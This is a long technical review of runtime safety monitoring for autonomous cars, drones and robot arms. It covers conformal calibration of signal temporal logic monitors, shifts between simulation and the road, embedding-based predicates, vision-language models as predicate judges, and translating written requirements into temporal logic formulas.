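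A constant C can make the bounds needlessly low. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb is equally likely to step out or wait. A network that predicts a single future may predict something in between, which makes its errors and C large, and the monitor subtracts the same C on empty roads too. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) instead trains a network to predict a quantile of the robustness for each state. Lindemann and colleagues object that this network needs retraining for every new property, and that the method requires a system whose future depends only on its current state. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) uses generative models, which can produce several different futures from the same state.

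### Which robustness counts as actual

In these tests, the simulator supplied the actual states. On a real road, the engineer must choose a source for the "actual robustness" in the calibration runs. If that source is the tracker's own output, C bounds the error in predicting the tracker's later output. A pedestrian the detector never finds affects neither the predicted nor the "actual" robustness, so missing the pedestrian does not raise the score.

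If the actual robustness comes from human labels, a missed pedestrian does produce a high score. The effect on C depends on how common such misses are. Suppose the detector misses a relevant pedestrian in 3 of the 99 calibration runs. Those three scores are among the highest, but C is the 95th smallest score, so it may be no higher than it would be without the misses. The guarantee still holds because it permits a 5 per cent error rate, and the missed pedestrians account for most of the permitted errors. If the detector misses a pedestrian in 8 runs, C rises to the size of those errors, and the monitor can certify hardly anything.

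Conformal prediction can therefore account for missed objects without a formula that defines "pedestrian", which the consistency properties of the object stream cannot do. But it bounds only how often the monitor is wrong, and does not help identify a particular drive on which the detector fails to detect someone.

### When operation differs from calibration

Engineers often calibrate in a simulator, where runs are easy to produce and the true states are available. A real car behaves a little differently, so its runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Zhao and colleagues keep a guarantee by assuming that the difference has a known upper limit, ε.

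The simplest measure of the difference is total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Suppose it is at most 0.03. If the score stays below C with a probability of 98 per cent in the simulator, it does so with a probability of at least 95 per cent on the road. To keep the error rate on the road at 5 per cent, the engineer must therefore calibrate for an error rate of 2 per cent. With 99 calibration runs, the options are:

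| Largest shift | Error left for calibration | Score that serves as C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 95th smallest |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 98th smallest |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 99th smallest |
| 0.05 or more | None | No finite bound |

In the last row more calibration runs do not help, because the shift alone could account for every permitted error.

Zhao and colleagues state their result for a whole family of measures called f-divergences. If D₀ is the distribution of runs in the simulator and D the one in operation, an f-divergence is

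∫ f(dD/dD₀) dD₀,

where dD/dD₀ is the factor by which a run is more or less likely in operation than in the simulator, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives total variation distance. For an event that has probability β in the simulator, the lowest probability it can have in operation is

g(β) = the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which β·f(z/β) + (1 − β)·f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

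For total variation distance, the left side of the inequality simplifies to |z − β|, so g(β) = max(0, β − ε), which is the subtraction in the table. For other divergences, one can compute g numerically. The limit ε applies to whole runs, but it also holds for the scores, because computing a score from each run cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

The direct method needs no other change. For the indirect method, Zhao and colleagues give each run a single score, so they no longer need to split the permitted failure probability among the future moments. They divide the prediction error at each moment by a typical large error for that moment, and the largest of these ratios is the run's score. With 99 runs, a permitted failure probability of 5 per cent and no shift, the 95th smallest score covers all moments at once, however many there are. A variant does the same with the margin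 of each predicate instead of the states.

### A drone swarm that flies slightly slower

Zhao and colleagues tested the methods on simulated drones flying past 14 obstacles, with a reference speed of 6 during calibration and 5.9 in the test. The monitor had to predict whether one drone would avoid the obstacles and the ground and reach its goal, with a permitted error rate of 20 per cent. Over 50 trials with 500 calibration runs each, the direct method's coverage centred above the required 80 per cent only when it was corrected. The indirect methods exceeded 80 per cent even without the correction, because they were conservative enough to compensate for the change in speed.

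The estimated total variation distance was 0.172. A drop in speed of less than 2 per cent thus accounted for 86 per cent of the permitted error and raised C from the 401st to the 487th smallest of 500 scores. At the 5 per cent error rate of the F-16 test, the method would have given no guarantee. The estimate may be somewhat too high, since it is the largest of three values computed from limited samples, but the difference between a simulator and a real street is surely larger than a small change in speed.

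The methods also work for STREL formulas, because the robustness of such a formula is a single number too. In a second test, drone 1 also had to be able at all times to reach a drone below 50 metres within a communication time of 6. The communication time between two linked drones was 0.2 times their distance, so the limit corresponded to a route of 30 metres. The predictor forecast the drones' positions, and the monitor calculated the communication times from them. The links between drones were fixed in advance. Zhao and colleagues note that links that disappear at random would be harder to predict.

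For five drones, the uncorrected direct method again fell short of 80 per cent. The computing times, which exclude the prediction of the positions, were:

| Method | Calibration, 5 drones (s) | Calibration, 10 drones (s) | One run, 5 drones (s) | One run, 10 drones (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 22.6 | 47.0 | 0.045 | 0.094 |
| Indirect, bounds on states | 0.09 | 0.18 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Indirect, bounds on predicates | 11.4 | 22.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

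The version that bounds states solves an optimisation problem for each predicate, drone and future moment, so it is too slow for a monitor that has to trigger a fallback within a second.

A comparison of three predictors shows why coverage alone is a poor measure of quality. With a target coverage of 70 per cent, the direct bounds held in 78 per cent of runs with a recurrent network, 69 per cent with a convolutional network and 87 per cent with a transformer. The transformer predicted the positions worst, and its errors made the bounds so low that they usually held but gave little information about the actual robustness.

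### Who supplies the limit on the shift

The guarantee depends on ε, which the method gives no way to determine before deployment. In the drone tests, Zhao and colleagues estimated ε by comparing 800 runs at the old speed with 500 at the new one. An engineer with 500 recorded runs from actual operation could calibrate on those directly and would need no correction.

Zhao and colleagues reply that they made the estimate only to validate the method. In practice, they regard ε as a setting that engineers use to make the monitor more cautious, much as designers of robust controllers assume a limit on disturbances. This is sensible, but it adds a condition to the result. The bound now holds with a probability of 95 per cent if the shift is at most 0.03, and possibly no one knows whether the shift is that small.

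A single limit also leaves out information about how conditions have changed. In the earlier example, the bound fails on 3 per cent of daytime drives and 23 per cent of night drives. If the share of night drives rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the error rate rises from 5 to 11 per cent. The total variation distance is then at least 0.3, far too large for the method. But if night drives are otherwise the same as before, the engineer can give each night calibration run a weight of 4 and each daytime run a weight of two-thirds, so that the weighted scores represent the new mixture.

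Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, use weights of this kind, estimating from a limited set of deployment data how much more or less likely each kind of run has become. They learn STL formulas that describe recorded behaviour rather than monitor a running system, but the same weighting would apply to error scores. It replaces the unknown limit with an estimated ratio, which can also be wrong, and it assumes that only the mix of situations changes. The weights do not help if the night drives in operation include rain and the calibration drives did not.

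### Checking more than once

The guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues applies to a prediction made at one time, fixed in advance, but a monitor in a car makes a new prediction several times a second. The error rate for a whole run can therefore be much higher than for one check. To keep the overall rate to 5 per cent over 20 checks, the engineer can allow each check an error rate of 0.25 per cent, which requires at least 399 calibration runs.

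A less wasteful solution is to use the largest score at any time in a run as that run's score. The resulting C then covers all the checks in a new run together. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* measures what this costs. Its monitor evaluates formulas about the recent past instead of predicting, but the calibration problem is the same. The table compares a bound that holds at one randomly chosen time with a bound that holds throughout the run, both with a probability of 90 per cent:

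| Data and property | Property held (% of time) | C, one random time | Certified (% of time) | C, whole run | Certified (% of time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated crossing, clearance in front | 100 | 0.39 | 96.7 | 5.82 | 49.8 |
| Waymo, clearance in front | 100 | 0.82 | 96.9 | 6.36 | 64.1 |
| Waymo, three safety-critical properties together | 34 | 4.48 | 2.6 | 11.94 | 0.0 |

At the crossing, the robot always had enough clearance, but the monitor with the stronger guarantee could confirm this only half the time, and it could never confirm the combined property. A car that switched to its fallback whenever this monitor failed to certify safety would be running on the fallback much of the time.

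The Waymo results probably also understate the difficulty on the road. The monitor's input was small top-down images drawn from the vehicles' recorded positions, so the network did not have to find vehicles in camera images.

### Alarms that change the outcome

A predictive monitor is useful because the car can respond to it, but the response changes the future that the monitor predicted. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) interprets a negative lower bound on the robustness as a sign of an imminent violation and uses it to trigger a safety override. In the example with a predicted robustness of 1.1 metres and a C of 1.4, the bound is negative even though the most likely outcome is safe, so some overrides will be unnecessary.

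Once the fallback takes over, no one can observe whether the predicted violation would have happened. The rest of the run also no longer resembles the calibration runs, in which the learned controller stayed in control to the end. A guarantee calibrated on those runs therefore does not cover predictions made after the first override.

The total variation argument partly solves the problem when overrides are rare. Until the first override, a run with the active monitor is identical to the same run without it. If the monitor intervenes in at most 2 per cent of runs, the two distributions differ by at most 0.02. The engineer can treat this as a shift and calibrate for an error rate of 3 per cent instead of 5, which makes C the 97th smallest of 99 scores. But a larger C lowers every bound and causes more overrides, so the engineer has to measure their frequency again and may have to repeat the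 correction. The argument fails if the monitor intervenes in 5 per cent of runs or more.

The engineer can instead collect new calibration runs with the monitor and fallback active and C held fixed. Those runs include the behaviour after an override, but they become outdated as soon as the engineer changes C, the fallback or the learned controller. To count false alarms, the engineer needs runs in which the monitor records alarms without acting on them. A simulator can continue the same run twice from the moment of the alarm, once with the fallback and once without. On a public road, a safety driver has to decide whether to let the car carry on.

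## Writing properties in reference images and ordinary language, 2023 to 2026

A monitor can predict whether the gap will stay above 5 metres because the car's software already estimates the gap. Many recent robot arms compute no such quantities. A single network, often a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its intermediate values are vectors of numbers, and no known entry in them represents "the gripper holds the cup".

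The gripper's position sensor is only a partial substitute. It measures how far the fingers have closed, and they close almost as far on a thin object as they do when the gripper is empty.

In a simulator, a monitor can compute predicates directly from the simulator's state. *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, computes predicates such as grasp and release from the simulator's full list of contacts and the pose and velocity of every body, none of which the arm's network receives. Such checks are also fast. *SPECOLA* (2026), a tool for evaluating robots against specifications, takes 3.3 milliseconds per step to read the simulator's state and 0.5 milliseconds to evaluate the formulas, while the network that controls the arm takes 15.7 milliseconds. A real arm has no list of contacts, so the monitor usually has to get the predicates from camera images.

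### Distance to reference images

Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL) lets an engineer define a predicate with pictures, for example several photographs of a gripper holding an object. A pretrained encoder network turns each picture and every new camera image into a vector called an embedding. The predicate is true if the new image's embedding is close enough to those of the reference pictures. *Pretrained Embeddings as a Behavior Specification Mechanism* (Kapoor, Hammer and colleagues, 2025) first used the logic for planning. Its planner predicts the embeddings that different action sequences would produce and chooses the sequence that best satisfies the formula. The 2026 paper by Kapoor and colleagues uses ETL for monitoring.

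A predicate has five parts:

- a set Z of target embeddings, computed from the reference images
- a distance function d between embeddings
- a threshold ε
- a comparison, such as ≤ or >
- a rule a for combining several distances, such as the minimum or maximum

For a new embedding z, the monitor computes

δ(z) = a({d(z, g) : g ∈ Z})

and compares the result with ε. With the minimum and ≤, one similar reference image is enough. With the maximum, the new image has to resemble all of them.

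Formulas combine these predicates as in LTL:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U φ

The operators keep their LTL meaning, but the trace is a sequence of embeddings. They have no time bounds, so the grammar cannot express "within 2 seconds". The robustness of a predicate δ(z) ≤ ε is ε − δ(z), and larger formulas combine these values using minima and maxima, as in STL.

In an example by Kapoor and colleagues, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the formula requires this to remain so, G (not grasped). The threshold is 0.409:

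| Step | Distance to the nearest reference image | Margin | Predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.327 | 0.082 | True |
| 13 | 0.374 | 0.035 | True |
| 14 | 0.403 | 0.006 | True |
| 15 | 0.427 | −0.018 | False |

"Always" takes the minimum margin, −0.018, so the trace violates the formula. The only negative margin is at step 15, when the gripper grasps the object. (The paper gives −0.019, presumably from unrounded distances.) The predicate only just holds at step 14, with a margin of 0.006, but the margins have no physical unit, so an engineer cannot tell from this how far the fingers were from the object.

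The monitor outputs +1 or −1 at each step, based on the trace so far, and has no "undecided" output. An output of −1 is final for an "always" formula, but for "the gripper eventually holds the cup", the monitor outputs −1 from the first step until the grasp. Kapoor and colleagues treat −1 as an alert, so an engineer using an "eventually" formula would have to ignore alerts until some deadline passes.

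### Two thresholds

Everything depends on ε, and Kapoor and colleagues set it from recorded runs in which the true value of the predicate is known for every frame. Their first method tries each recorded distance as a threshold and keeps the one with the highest F1 score. F1 combines precision and recall, here counted in frames:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP counts correct reports, FP false ones and FN missed frames.

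The second method uses conformal prediction to set the threshold. In each calibration run, it finds the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate truly holds, because any smaller threshold would miss at least one of them. It then uses a high-ranking value from these distances as the threshold. With 40 runs and a permitted error rate of 10 per cent, this is the 37th smallest. In a new run from the same conditions, the monitor has at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting every frame in which the predicate holds. If a formula contains two such predicates, the chance of detecting every such frame for both is at least 80 per cent.

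The guarantee covers missed detections but not false ones, and which of the two is dangerous depends on the formula. For "never come near the obstacle", a missed detection hides a violation, so a generous threshold is the cautious choice. In the example above, a false detection is the danger, because with a threshold of 0.43, step 15 would also count as "not grasped" and the violation would go unreported.

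### Navigation, simulated arms and real recordings

Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on a simulated Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They used the encoder of a network trained on this kind of task. For the predicate "at goal A", the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. The monitor also matched the true states in over 98 per cent of frames, but this is a weak test because, judging from the published figures, the car was at the goal in only about 5 per cent of frames. A monitor that never reported the goal would have matched the true states in about 95 per cent.

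The conformal threshold does not always raise recall above that of the threshold with the best F1 score. For the zone that the car had to avoid, recall fell from 0.94 to 0.92. On a simulated pick-and-place task, it fell from 0.999 to 0.883 for grasping and from 1.000 to 0.916 for placing. In these cases the best-F1 threshold was the more permissive of the two, so an engineer who chose the conformal threshold for safety would have missed more true cases.

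On three simulated tasks for robot arms, Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with two methods that measure how unfamiliar an image is compared with successful runs. PCA-kmeans uses the distance to the nearest cluster of embeddings, and logpZO uses a model of their probability density. The table gives F1 scores:

| Task | ETL, best-F1 threshold | ETL, conformal threshold | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
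| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Pick and place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

The advantage is small, and it disappears when the conformal threshold is used. All the methods did poorly at sorting, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect this is because the changes in the images were ambiguous in the embeddings.

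The third test used DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms. ETL reached an average F1 of 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model (a network that answers written questions about images). The comparison covers five episodes and uses a 2024 version of Qwen2-VL with only 2 billion parameters, so it does not show what current vision-language models can do. ETL also had an encoder trained on DROID. Even so, Qwen2-VL did better on the longest task, a chain of four steps, scoring 0.585 against ETL's 0.531.

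The monitor did less well in a further test on DROID. Kapoor and colleagues selected 25 episodes in which the arm grasps an object and then releases it, and used 10 for calibration and 15 for testing. The predicate "holding" reached an F1 of 0.666, but "released" reached only 0.258, with a recall of 1.000, a precision of 0.162 and agreement in 16.3 per cent of frames. These figures mean that the monitor reported a release in practically every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go.

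They add that the monitor still found the right order, a grasp followed by a release, in every episode. However, the formula passed vacuously. This result was almost guaranteed, because every episode had been chosen for containing that order, and a monitor that reports a release all the time will always find one after a grasp.

An engineer could avoid part of the problem by using temporal operators to express the history. One image can show that the gripper is open, but not that it was holding something earlier. The formula F (holding ∧ F open) uses only two predicates, each of which a single image can show.

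Kapoor and colleagues took most of the ground-truth labels in this test from the gripper's position sensor and labelled frames by hand only where the sensor was not sufficient. A frame counted as "holding" if the sensor's value exceeded 0.5, so a gripper that had closed on nothing would also count. For "holding", the test therefore measured how well images reproduce a signal the robot already has.

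*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* uses physical units instead. Its network learns to output the robustness of a fixed set of building blocks, such as "the clearance has been sufficient for the last K steps", and the monitor combines them with "and" and "or" without further training. The paper proves that no smaller set of outputs would support all these combinations with a decoder that does not amplify errors. However, the training recordings must contain the true distances, so the method suits clearance better than a concept like "holding", which may have nothing to measure.

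### Asking a vision-language model

Instead of using reference images, an engineer can also ask a vision-language model a question such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?" The model's yes-or-no answer becomes the value of the predicate, and an ordinary monitor evaluates the formula.

Liang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *RT-NeuS*, apply this idea to long videos. One of their questions is what a man does with tree branches after he finds them and strips off the bark. The system proceeds as follows:

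1. It turns the question into three propositions (he finds branches, he debarks them, he uses them) and a temporal formula for their order.
2. It divides the video into short windows, and a vision-language model gives each proposition a confidence between 0 and 1 in each window.
3. It builds a probabilistic state machine from these values, with one state per window.
4. A model checker computes the probability that the video satisfies the formula and returns the matching part, from which the vision-language model answers the question.

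Its predecessor, *NeuS-QA* (2025), is up to 10 per cent more accurate on questions about complicated sequences than models that receive only a sample of frames, but almost 130 times slower. The second step takes most of the time because it calls the model once for each proposition in each window. An hour of video split into one-second windows, with three propositions, needs 10,800 calls.

RT-NeuS processes the images of each window once for all propositions and skips windows that a faster network classifies as irrelevant or repetitive. This makes it up to 13 times faster, but it would still be about ten times slower than plain prompting if both maximum figures applied to the same video. It sets every proposition to false in windows it discards as irrelevant. That is reasonable when searching for a scene, but a safety monitor would then treat events it had not checked for as not having happened.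 Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot recover an event lost this way.

Delay matters more on a moving machine. If each answer takes 0.2 seconds, checking a formula's three predicates one after the other takes 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 9 metres. *ReAP* (2026), a paper on predicting robot failures, notes that monitors based on models with billions of parameters need far more computation than lightweight ones that run at every step.

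Some monitors rely on the model for the whole verdict. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) prompts a model to predict whether a robot will fail, given a video, a task description and a time limit. The prompt also includes the elapsed time, because a slow robot halfway through its task looks the same as one that is stuck. The model's verdict has to account for both the deadline and the video, whereas a formula would state the deadline exactly and depend on the model only for the predicates.

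Vision-language models vary widely in how accurately they judge single predicates. In *ViPlan*, Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) used these models to determine which predicates were true, as input to a planning program. They screened 21 open models and ran the full benchmark on the best five. With coloured blocks on a table, the stronger models were almost always right about predicates such as "left of" and "on". In a simulated household, even the strongest had accuracy below 90 per cent for "next to", "open" and "reachable".

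The programs that relied on these answers completed 46 per cent of the block tasks but only 5 per cent of the household tasks. A household task can need up to 120 answers, and one error can ruin the plan. If each answer were correct with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others, all 120 would be correct in 30 per cent of tasks. At 90 per cent, all 120 would be correct in about 3 tasks in a million. The chance of an error grows in the same way when a monitor checks an "always" formula over many images.

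Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently improve their results. GPT-5.2, the newest closed model that Merler and colleagues tested for reference, scored about the same overall as GPT-4.1.

Vision-language models may also give the expected answer instead of the one the image supports. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) tested six open models on driving scenes and found biases towards "yes" or "no", little reaction to changes in the scene, and confident decisions even without an image. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, which must detect when the expected outcome has not happened. For example, after the instruction "pick up the cup", a model may answer yes to "Is the robot holding the cup?" even if the robot has failed to pick it up.

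### From written requirements to formulas

Language models can also write the formula. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a trained model translates a requirement into LTL one symbol at a time, and a grammar restricts it to symbols that can continue a valid formula. A repair step then corrects any remaining syntax errors. Finally, the system checks that the formula is well formed, that some trace can satisfy it, and that it is not trivial.

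Of the formulas it produced, 86.2 per cent passed all three checks, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the intended formula, so at least two-thirds of those that passed had the wrong meaning.

Other papers report far higher accuracy. Req2LTL, the tool in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), uses GPT-4o to break a requirement down into an intermediate form before producing the formula, and matched the reference formula exactly in about 95 per cent of cases. The difference lies largely in the sentences:

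| Tool | Short benchmark sentences (% exact matches) | Requirements in context (% equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| Req2LTL with GPT-4o | 94.5 to 96.7 | – |
| NL2TL | 96.0 to 96.5 | 6.8 |
| NeuroNL2LTL | – | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples | – | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o, given five examples | – | 14.7 |

NL2TL, an earlier translation tool, falls from 96 per cent in one test to 7 per cent in the other, although the lower score counts only exact matches, a stricter criterion. The benchmark sentences are short and regular, with abstract placeholders instead of real events. The general-purpose models in the table date from 2024, so the last two rows don't show how newer models perform.

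A typical error is to attach a condition to the wrong moment. Consider the instruction "Reach the tray within 10 seconds and keep the cup upright for 5 seconds". It has two readings:

- F[0,10] tray ∧ G[0,5] upright
- F[0,10] (tray ∧ G[0,5] upright)

In the first formula, the 5 seconds start immediately, and in the second they start when the arm reaches the tray. If the arm reaches the tray after 8 seconds and tips the cup over for good at 9, it satisfies the first formula and violates the second. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gave ChatGPT five ambiguous sentences and asked for all valid readings. ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, 11 of which matched a valid reading. Its main error was wrong anchoring in time, and it did not reliably find every reading.

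The formula that Liang and colleagues print for the man with the branches has a fault of the same kind:

(F finds ∧ F debarks) U uses

Under the usual definitions, "F finds" must hold at every moment until he uses the branches, so he must find branches in the window just before he uses them, or later. A video in which he finds branches in the first window, debarks them in the second and uses them in the third violates the formula. A video that starts with him using branches satisfies it, even if he never finds any. F (finds ∧ F (debarks ∧ F uses)) expresses the intended order.

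### When the monitor and the robot make the same mistake

A monitor that reads the same vectors as the controller it checks can share that controller's weaknesses. Suppose an encoder maps a gripper holding a transparent cup and an empty gripper to nearly the same vector. If the cup slips out, the network that controls the arm continues as before, and the monitor reports that the gripper is still holding the cup. Kapoor and colleagues concede that ETL works only as well as the encoder separates the relevant concepts.

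A monitor can still be useful when it shares a network with the controller, because the network's internal values may contain signs of failure that don't appear in its outputs. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Bhatt, Scheutz and Topcu (2026) trained a small monitor on the inner layers of the model that controls the arm. On tasks absent from training, its bounds on missed failures and false alarms held in up to 86 per cent of runs, compared with at most 21 per cent for the other methods they tested.

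One reply to the objection is to give the monitor a separate encoder, which helps to the extent that the two networks fail on different images. If the arm's network misjudges 2 per cent of frames and the monitor misjudges 5 per cent, both will be wrong on 0.1 per cent of frames when their errors are independent. If the monitor also fails on every frame the arm's network misjudges, it catches none of the arm's errors. Two encoders trained on similar pictures may well be closer to the second case, and no encoder can help when the gripper blocks the camera's view of the object. A force sensor in the fingers would be more independent of the arm's network than a second encoder.

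Calibration on labelled runs accounts for errors that both networks share, because the labels come from neither network. If the encoder confuses held and empty grippers, that error appears in the calibration data, and the threshold or error bound reflects it. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes this approach because a vision-language model's own estimate of safety may be overconfident. Its monitor receives a camera image with the car's planned path drawn in, and returns "safe", "unsafe" or both. Calibration limits the probability of missing an unsafe path if the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

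That condition is hard to maintain when developers keep retraining the robot, because a new version of the network moves the arm differently and produces different images. Calibration also brings back some of the work that reference images were supposed to save. An engineer adding a new concept such as "dropping" no longer has to train a classifier, but someone still has to label the frames in which the robot drops something.

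Errors in the formula need a different check. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), another paper on translating requirements, points out that when a single language model produces the formula, nothing external checks for the model's blind spots from training. A person could review each formula, and Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this. They asked 62 participants, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL formulas would keep a player safe and let it complete its task in a game of capture the flag. On average, 45 per cent of the answers were correct. The participants tended to approve what they saw, so they were more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones.

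*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, notes that there is no safeguard once a formula reaches a tool, because the tool applies whatever it receives. In the experiment in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), the language model explains each formula in plain words. This makes review easier, but a model that has misread the requirement can describe the intended property alongside a formula that expresses a different one.

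Concrete runs are easier to judge than formulas. An engineer can say whether an arm that reaches the tray after 8 seconds and tips the cup over at 9 has done what it was told, and the answer shows which of the two readings is correct without anyone having to parse them. Reviewing the formula does not check its predicates, however. A person can confirm that F (holding ∧ F open) describes a grasp followed by a release without knowing whether a distance of 0.409 separates a held cup from an empty gripper.
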